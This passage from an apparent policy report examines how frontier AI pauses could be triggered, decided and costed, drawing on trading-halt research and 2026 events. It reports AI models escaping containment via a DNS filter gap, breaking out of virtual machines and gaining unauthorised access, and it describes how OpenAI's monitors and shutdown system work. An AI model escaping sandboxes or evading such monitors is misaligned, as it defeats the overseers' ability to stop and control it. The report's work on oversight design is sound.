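The figure would come from the company's own job records, which an auditor would check. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that a company could use computing power that is missing from the records, or classify capabilities research as something else. Either could happen without an outright lie, because staff under pressure may settle every doubtful case in the company's favour. Executives could also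 deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported giving its researchers 20 percent might really be giving them 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than the cap allows. That would be a large breach, but the share would still be far below the 66 percent in their example of a company without a cap.

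Outsiders have so far had little chance to measure how developers divide their computing power between capabilities and safety work. METR planned to check this at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's visit, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports this but gives no reason for the decision. A regulator who relied on this measure would need a legal right to the records.

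### How much AI speeds up AI research

Many supporters of pacing worry most about AI that builds better AI, so tracking that process would measure the danger most directly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already includes a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

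METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to try to measure the speed-up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

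The estimate depends heavily on how METR did the analysis:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores on its version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse those scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower number in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

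Readers cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a report on why a company is advancing quickly could help its rivals do the same. But it means the best evidence for this trigger variable will often be too sensitive to publish.

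The threshold also left room for dispute about when the company had crossed it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

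Anthropic announced on November 10, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. If METR is right that the threshold was crossed in July, almost four months passed before the announcement, which is about how long time horizons take to double.

### What caused the acceleration

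METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But training compute leaves out the experiments that come before a training run, so Tadepalli can still attribute much of the acceleration to research computing.

He divides it using the formula labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour. If the company keeps its research computing the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If it also doubles its research computing, so that researchers can test the extra ideas, the pace of progress doubles. Labour accounts for 55 percent of that gain and computing power for 45 percent. Applying the 55 percent to METR's 80 percent gives AI a direct share of 0.80 × 0.55, or 44 percent.

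The calculation assumes that the company could increase its research computing in proportion to its labour. If chips were scarce or expensive, it would have added fewer, and more of the increase should be credited to AI. The two sides also partly disagree about what counts as caused by AI. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had produced more ideas, someone could fairly say that AI caused the whole increase.

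The second condition of Anthropic's threshold, though, depends on what caused the speedup, so a company could accept that its progress had doubled and still deny that AI was responsible. Asking about the cause makes sense because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, and few people would call that AI building itself. But if models become dangerous faster, society has less time to prepare, whatever the cause. A rule that counted only the overall pace would be harder to dispute.

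### Chips built to stay under a threshold

Companies have already designed products around thresholds for AI hardware. In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits, one on computing power and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. The speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of Nvidia's A100 chip. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept its full computing power. Nvidia followed it with the H800, a slowed-down version of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model.

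The US closed this gap a year later by dropping the condition on data exchange. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power than the H100 but faster memory, making it well suited to running finished models. In April 2025, the US began requiring a licence for that chip too.

Nvidia broke no rule by doing this. It gave up the quality the regulator measured and kept as much as it could of the qualities customers wanted. AI companies could respond to a limit on loss or training compute in the same way, by moving their effort to whatever the limit doesn't cover. The US rule had the advantage that officials could look up a chip's specifications, but they still took a year to respond to the first redesign.

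### Traders who used the threshold itself

Traders on the Shenzhen stock exchange found a way to profit from a price limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019) studied records of individual accounts there in *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*. Large investors tended to buy a stock on the day it rose to its 10 percent limit and sell it the next day. The more they bought on the first day, the more the price later fell back.

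The strategy could work because a stock that reaches its limit attracts attention and leaves some buyers with unfilled orders. Those buyers return the next morning, and the large investors sell to them. To test whether the limit itself was responsible, the researchers compared trading in stocks before and after the exchange moved them to a stricter 5 percent limit.

These traders wanted the price to reach the limit, unlike traders in the magnet effect, who hurry to finish a sale before the market closes. An AI company could also benefit from crossing a threshold if the rule restricted the whole industry. Suppose the leading company has just finished a training run and its rivals are about to start theirs. If the leader now crosses the threshold, the pause keeps its rivals behind it. Pausing only the company that crosses the threshold removes this incentive.

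### When people expect officials to act on a signal

A signal can lose information even when nobody tries to manipulate it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) proves this in a theoretical model of officials who use market prices to decide when to intervene.

Suppose a share in a sound bank is worth $100. A share in a weak bank is worth $60 if nobody helps and $100 if the supervisor steps in. The supervisor can't see which banks are weak, so it plans to help any bank whose share price falls to $60. Investors know that one bank is weak but expect the supervisor to rescue it, so they pay $100. The supervisor sees a price of $100 and does nothing. If investors had expected it to do nothing, the price would have been $60 and the supervisor would have stepped in. No price is consistent with both the investors' expectations and the supervisor's plan.

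The problem disappears if the supervisor's own inspectors can tell a weak bank from a sound one, because the supervisor can then interpret a price of $100. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices and the supervisor's own information complement each other, so a supervisor cannot replace its inspectors with a price.

This problem affects any trigger variable that contains a forecast, but not a count of training compute, which is the same whatever people expect. For example, if assessors under the AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk expect the government to step in at 1 percent a month, they have reason to think the danger is smaller and may report a figure below 1 percent. The same applies to Anthropic's threshold, which counts expected progress, if the company's forecast already assumes that a pause would slow that progress.

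A regulator can reduce the problem by asking forecasters what would happen if nobody intervened, so that they leave the government's response out of their estimates. But once the government does intervene, nobody can find out whether the forecasts were right, and the regulator would have little evidence about which forecasters to trust.

### Using several measures together

Kaplan would keep loss as a published measure and add three others: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. A company could still distort any one measure, but it would have more trouble distorting all of them consistently.

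An auditor could look for models whose index score is much higher than their loss would predict. Ivanov's formula accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in scores among the models he studied, so a model that scored far above the prediction would be worth investigating. A high score would not prove cheating, because good training can also produce one. OpenAI's o3 would have stood out next to GPT-4o for that reason.

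Kaplan observes that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most. A regulator could therefore reasonably tighten a restriction because a company's loss had fallen below a limit, but should not relax one because the loss was still high. Low training compute is not a good reason to relax a restriction either, since McCandlish's disclosure shows that a model can be at the frontier with a fairly small training run.

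The variables could also serve different purposes. Training compute is available first, so it could be used to determine which models a company must test, with a threshold low enough to catch efficient developers. Loss could then provide an early warning during pretraining, and the index could determine which stage applies once the model is complete. The speed-up takes too long to estimate for it to trigger a restriction by itself, but a regulator could estimate it every few months to check whether the thresholds are still far enough apart.

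## Who should decide: an automatic rule or a person

After a trigger variable is measured, a person or a system still has to act on the result. American exchanges use software to halt trading across the market under a rule that the SEC has already approved. In the AI pauses of 2026, companies mostly decided what to stop and for how long as events unfolded.

### Rules against discretion

*On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) compares trading halts that follow a fixed rule with halts that officials call when they see fit. Discretion is attractive because traders can't easily act before a halt they can't predict.

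An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose being locked in by a halt costs a trader ten times as much as selling early. The trader then sells early once the chance of an imminent halt exceeds 10 percent. If a rule halts trading when the market is down 7 percent, the trader sells at 6.9 percent, because a further drop of a tenth of a point will bring a halt. Now suppose officials decide when to halt trading, and are equally likely to do so at any point between 5 and 10 percent. If the market is down 6.9 percent and still trading, the chance that the next tenth of a point brings a halt is 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 3 percent, so the trader waits. The chance exceeds 10 percent only after the market has fallen 9 percent, and four times out of five officials will have halted trading by then.

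Leaving the decision to a person also has drawbacks. Officials need time to decide, and on March 16, 2020, they would have had one second to decide whether to halt trading. Firms that expect to lose from a halt will press officials not to call it, and afterwards the losers may suspect favouritism. Some economists prefer fixed rules because traders can plan around them. However, Subrahmanyam's model in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules* (1997) predicts that such planning can make trading more expensive for small investors, because well-informed traders hold back to avoid triggering a halt.

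For AI, the case for discretion depends on who decides when to pause. A company that decides on its own pauses can predict them, so discretion doesn't stop it from rushing. An outside official could make pauses hard to predict, but companies would then find it harder to have safeguards ready in time.

### How exchanges combine the two

Exchanges use fixed rules for sudden price moves and rely on human judgment for other events, such as suspected fraud or important pending company news. In September 2001, American stock markets closed for four days after the terrorist attacks, although no index had crossed a threshold. Officials also halt trading when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance. *Report on Trading Halts and Market Closures*, from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, explains that such a halt gives buyers and sellers time to reach a new price.

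Discretionary decisions can be hard for outsiders to understand even when they are frequent. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) studied halts in individual stocks between 2012 and 2015. Prices moved by 11 percent on average around these halts, and 97 percent of trading days had five or more of them. Yet the reasoning behind the halts remained a "mystery", a word the study takes from the Wall Street Journal.

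Exchanges and lawmakers have placed two limits on the discretion to halt trading that would suit AI. On the New York exchange, the dealer responsible for a stock needed a floor official's permission to call a halt before an expected announcement. Requiring permission matters because a dealer may want a halt to avoid losses or blame when the exchange would rather keep trading. The second limit is an expiry date. Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can suspend trading in one stock for up to ten business days. It can suspend trading in the whole market for up to 90 days, provided the President does not disapprove.

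### The AI pauses of 2026

Each of the four main pauses of 2026 was a company's own decision.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that an unreleased model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run began again on August 28 under new security requirements |
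| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | A research model in training reached the public internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and other services to customers | Ended on October 1, with frontier training moved offline |
| Anthropic's hold on releases, announced November 30 | Filters against misuse that the company wants to improve | General release of new frontier models | Service with existing models | Until the filters improve |
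| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, announced November 30 | No incident; the company wanted more time for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, to January |

OpenAI had already made smaller pauses in July. It suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that its tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it then built new tests from those failures. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to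 frontier research".

When the restrictions on Astra began on August 7, OpenAI paused every internal activity involving the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Many of these activities were still paused on August 18, and the company moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. This order matters when designing a pause, because stopping safety research too wastes part of the time the pause gains.

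Anthropic judged that month's events differently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* recounts that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but that the company published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. In late September, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reported that Anthropic had since moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The two companies had similar evidence but acted weeks apart, which a common rule would have made less likely.

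One alarm can lead to several decisions, as it did when OpenAI paused training in September. A research model had been given a search task and only a stored copy of the web. It reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filter for DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

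OpenAI first stopped only that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company promised to keep the pause until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for further gaps. It abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment work.

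The pause ended on October 1, and frontier training now runs without live internet access, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains. Three weeks after the restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company's strongest models had attacked its defences, finding ways out of hardened virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) and new paths to the internet.

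### Whether a written threshold set off any of them

Only the August 7 restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold that a company had written down beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

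The definition contains no number, so people had to judge whether Astra met it. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra did, and acted on that basis. It did not confirm that Astra was Critical until September 1, so waiting for certainty would have delayed its response by 25 days. A rule that restricts a model when nobody can rule out danger will cause more false alarms, but in this case the alarm was correct.

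In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It had some evidence for the second claim. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while an earlier model tried to in 56 percent of trials. But OpenAI stood to gain from the release, and it had written the threshold, designed the test and judged the result itself.

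OpenAI first attributed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but later described it mainly as time to strengthen its systems after the incident. In September, an assumption in the safety case failed, but no written threshold required the company to stop all its other frontier training. Amodei presents Anthropic's November measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants.

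A written rule contributed to one pause, and incidents or executives' judgement explain most of the others. Written thresholds may still have helped indirectly, because OpenAI knew what to test Astra for and had already promised to respond. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run can continue. This standing requirement would replace some decisions made after an incident.

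A company can also rewrite a threshold just as it starts to matter. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework now that models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. OpenAI had good reasons, since most of the framework dated from 2023 and the company wanted broader safeguards. But American exchanges cannot change their thresholds on their own. They must file a proposal, which the SEC publishes and then approves or rejects.

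### An automatic stop within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since automated the smallest kind of pause, which stops a single job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can cut off a model's output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains the steps:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model that is doing the job.
2. If they find a problem, they alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk.
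3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room works again. OpenAI built it this way so that a failure stops models instead of removing their restrictions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from a Japanese news site, adds that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

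In September, such a system could have saved most of the two and a half hours between the alert and the manual stop. It could not have made the alert come sooner, because the 35 seconds begin only once a monitor or a person decides to intervene. The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to what a model is trying to do.

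In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for alerts that go to people, which combines automation with judgement. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Regulators could also make pausing the default on a longer timescale, for example by giving a company two weeks to challenge a test result before a waiting period begins. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it covers.

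Control Room works well as the lowest stage of a graduated scheme because a false alarm does little more than interrupt one job. But it responds to what a model does in a particular job and can't determine whether the company should train a more capable model. That decision affects the whole company for months, so it requires evidence that a monitor can't supply in seconds.

### Anthropic's threshold and the word "expected"

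Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress concerns that larger decision. When the company announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold, it relied on the part of the rule that counts expected progress.

Counting expected progress makes sense for a rule that has to take effect early. Anthropic deserves some credit for its early announcement, since it could have waited for stronger evidence before saying something that might worry investors. But outsiders cannot check when a company formed an expectation. Anthropic based its announcement on future models, so it could accept that it had met the threshold without settling whether its mid-July models had already crossed it, which METR found plausible.

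Meeting the threshold also did not automatically stop training. Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining 20 days later, but forecasters think this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only days. In February, the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A threshold based on expectations needs a forecaster, a date and a fixed consequence. For example, the company and an outside evaluator could each estimate every quarter how likely the pace is to double within six months. If either put the chance above 50 percent, a waiting period would begin. They could still disagree about the forecast, but neither could delay the restriction by refusing to forecast.

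### The company as decider

A company learns of a problem first and can stop its own work without waiting for a law or a court. OpenAI responded to Astra within days, faster than most regulators could have. A company's staff also know which jobs to stop and which safety work to protect.

The obvious objection to letting a company's own people decide is that the company pays for every day of delay. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they tried to strengthen that oversight. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions and considers the most important one to be the requirement that directors weigh only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. Under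 Delaware's statement, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. This power protects against a threshold that is too lenient, but it covers only releases, and the committee still depends on the company for its information.

Companies could lose less by stopping together, but competition law makes this risky. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government rule would let companies slow down at the same time with much less legal risk.

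### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company without being its employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

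OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay a report. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and notes that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry.

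One argument for letting these evaluators decide is that they can see internal models and data but don't depend on sales. METR's dispute with Anthropic over the mid-July models shows that an embedded evaluator can contradict its host. But these evaluators have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. An examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

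Giving evaluators the power to stop work would also make their job harder. They currently need a company's agreement to get access, so a company that feared their verdict could narrow that access or invite a more lenient evaluator next time. Staff might also speak less openly to someone who could halt their project. A law could guarantee evaluators' access and the publication of their findings, but give someone else the power to order a stop. Evaluators would then do the work they do best, supplying evidence for that decision.

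### A licensed auditor

A licensed auditor, such as the outside testers in Amodei's proposed law, could have a duty to refuse approval. It could also lose its licence for careless work, which gives it a reason to refuse that an invited evaluator lacks. Several auditors could hire specialists faster than a government department can.

Auditors may be too lenient if the AI companies they audit choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the firms whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI company would likewise prefer an auditor with a record of approving models. The government could remove most of the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a levy on the industry. This would not give auditors better tests, however, and Westover's prediction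 that they will approve dangerous models is based mainly on the weakness of the tests.

For now, auditors are better able to certify that a company has kept to a waiting period or a compute cap than to judge how dangerous a model is.

### Government, and what the law allows now

A government can bind every company in its territory, and voters can remove the people in charge. It can also act on secrets that a company would never let an evaluator publish. Besides the delays that Sacks predicts, the main danger is that a government could stop a model for political reasons. The defined process in Amodei's proposal, courts and an expiry date would all reduce that danger.

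Existing laws give governments much less power to stop development than these arguments might suggest.

| Law | Main tools | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | Published frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, fines | No specific power to stop training or release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines | No specific power to stop training or release |
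| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, model evaluations, fines | The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market |

New York and California both considered going further. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. The remaining rules depend on timely information. California generally gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, but OpenAI's model spent less than three hours outside its limits in September.

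The EU power is the strongest of the three. It comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, and a company that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But it concerns a model's availability on the European market, so the Commission would have little power over a training run in Texas, or over a company that used the model only to build its successor.

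The companies' own rules therefore go further than the law in some respects. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the California and EU requirements, and noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond those requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. Members of Congress were pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

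No national government can decide for the rest of the world. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Countries could agree on a measure for triggering a pause more easily than on a common regulator, since few would let a foreign official halt their companies' work.

The exchange model supports dividing the decisions between software and people instead of giving them all to one decider. Software can stop a single job, because speed matters and a mistaken stop does little harm. A company should be free to pause more of its work at any time, and embedded evaluators can report whether it has crossed a public threshold. Based on that report, a government agency could order a cap or a halt on training, with written reasons and an expiry date. The agency would also have to approve any change to the threshold,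 so that a company could not relax it just as its model reached it.

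## What a partial halt costs, and where the activity goes

Even when a trading halt works as intended, it stops people from making trades they want to make and can push trading into other markets. Economists have measured these effects on several exchanges. Nobody has done so for an AI pause, which would also affect customers and safety researchers.

### What halts have cost traders

Critics say price limits carry volatility over to later days, slow prices in reaching their proper level and block useful trades. In *Price Limit Performance* (1997), Kim and Rhee tested all three criticisms on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They compared stocks that hit their daily limit between 1989 and 1992 with stocks that moved at least 80 or 90 percent of the way there. The stocks that hit the limit were more volatile over the following days, which suggests the limit had only postponed some of the movement.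 The other two tests also supported the critics.

Stocks that hit their limits may be more volatile to begin with, which weakens the comparison. *Volatility and Daily Price Limits* repeated the volatility test with data from 2001 to 2005, when Tokyo stocks hit their limits 6,176 times, and matched those stocks with others that had been equally likely to hit theirs. Volatility carried over after price rises but not after falls. Ding's master's thesis, *Price Limits Are Not Always Bad* (2006), found that volatility also carried over in stocks that came close to the limit without hitting it. The limits therefore probably caused only part of what Kim and Rhee measured. But Ding also found that prices more often kept moving in the same direction after hitting a limit, as they would if the limit had delayed them.

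Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the five-minute pauses in single stocks that American exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. They found that pauses helped traders work out a new price but made the market less stable afterwards. In the working-paper version (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017), they compared 195 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with 1,755 price moves in the same stocks before the rule existed. Each of those moves exceeded 5 percent in five minutes, enough to cause a pause under the later rule. Volatility after a pause was about twice as high as after a similar move without one, and the difference lasted about 30 minutes. The spread between the best buying and selling prices also widened, which made trading more expensive.

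In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada (2026) found the opposite in Tokyo, where pauses cut volatility over the next half hour by about 31 percent and narrowed spreads. Their method relied on Tokyo setting its thresholds in yen. A 30-yen threshold is 3 percent of a 1,000-yen share but only 2 percent of a 1,500-yen share, so similar stocks can have different chances of a pause for reasons unrelated to how nervous traders are.

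Kasahara and Yamada suspect that other changes in the American market between the two periods affected the Nasdaq result. But they compared only stocks subject to the rule, so they could not detect harm from having the rule at all. Hautsch and Horvath did find such harm, in the form of higher volatility in the half hour before a pause. Also, an American pause lasts five minutes, while a Tokyo pause can end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. The benefit in Tokyo was weaker for volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

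Evidence from other halts is also mixed. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found that after halts on European exchanges in 2016, volatility was lower but bid-ask spreads were wider. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and spreads rose when trading resumed after the four market-wide American halts of March 2020, although people bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-stock ones, which is some evidence for keeping a halt narrow.

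### How pressure moves to linked markets

People who can't sell during a trading halt may look for a similar investment to sell instead, one that is still trading. Sifat and Mohamad report that some researchers want exchanges to coordinate their halts for this reason. A halt also removes prices that traders elsewhere rely on, so it can disturb a linked market even if no sellers move there.

On August 24, 2015, late openings and trading pauses in many US stocks disrupted the pricing of exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of stocks and can be traded throughout the day. If a fund becomes cheaper than its stocks, traders normally buy the fund and sell the stocks, which brings the two prices back together. That morning, traders could not tell what the baskets were worth or sell the stocks in them, so many stopped buying the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell more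 than 20 percent, while the index was down only about 5 percent. The SEC counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 funds and stocks that day.

AI development can shift in similar ways. If a rule stops pretraining, a company can move its chips to reinforcement learning. If the rule covers only the largest companies, researchers can take jobs at smaller ones, and work can continue in countries without the rule. This displacement is most harmful when the work goes to a less careful developer, because the company that obeys the rule falls behind while the public gets little extra safety.

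### Who bears an AI pause

The cost of an AI pause falls on different people depending on what it stops.

| Restriction | Customers | Safety researchers | Smaller firms | The restricted developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on release | Wait for the new model | Staff can study it, but most outsiders can't | Can't build products on it | Loses sales but keeps its research pace |
| Waiting period before a model may do AI research | Can get the new model on time | Unaffected if the rule exempts safety work | Little effect | Uses an older model for research |
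| Compute cap | Get more service now but better models later | May get more chips | Gain ground if they train rival models | Research slows, but chips can earn money |
| Stop to all frontier training | Keep existing models but wait for better ones | Have no newer models to study | Gain ground if the rule exempts them | Staff and chips may sit idle, and rivals catch up |

Customers lose least when a company keeps serving them during a pause, as OpenAI did in September 2026. They still go without whatever a better model would have done for them, which may mean a few weeks of slower work for a software company but could mean later treatment for a patient.

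Safety researchers can gain from a pause in capabilities research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models pauses during which safety research continues, so that knowledge builds up before the next increase in danger. In practice, researchers need access to the newest model and enough chips to study it. A waiting period that exempts safety work meets these needs well. A hold on release helps a company's own staff but can shut out academics, who may have no other way to test the model.

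A partial halt hurts small firms that build products on frontier models, because the next model arrives late, but it gives small firms that train rival models time to catch up. A rule that exempts small developers protects the firms training rival models but does nothing for those building on frontier models.

A paused developer also has to keep paying for its chips. Gan, citing Anthropic's share-sale filing, reports that the company buys most of its computing power under commitments lasting several years. It spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $430 million a week, so leaving everything idle for six weeks would waste about $2.6 billion. A partial halt would cost much less, because the company could use many of the chips to serve customers. The filing says demand has historically exceeded capacity, but warns that some equipment might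 not suit a different use.

### Gan's model of who should give up computing power

To do more safety research, a company has to take chips from either customers or capabilities research. Gan's model compares these two options by how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe for a given loss of service to customers.

The model starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company gives 50 percent of its computing power to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. The danger at any moment is:

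hazard = (risk from using AI at its present level + risk from each advance × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research adds knowledge that reduces every later risk. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard summed over the whole period. At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

Taking chips from customers reduces their service but does not delay any new capability. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for the finished AI. Halving the share of chips used for capabilities research delays the finished AI by only 4.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and the company keeps adding chips.

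In the main comparison, customers may lose about two months' worth of service over the 18 months. If the company takes a constant share of chips from them, safety research gets 14.8 percent of the chips and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the company instead gives safety research more than a third of the chips at the start and gradually returns them to customers, the probability falls to 51 percent. Starting early helps because the company has fewer chips then, so customers give up less, and because the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the danger still to come. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent, giving safety research the larger share early cuts it to 14 percent.

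These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Much of the improvement comes from the most important assumption, which is how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project had guessed that a good system of safety cases would reduce the probability from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match.

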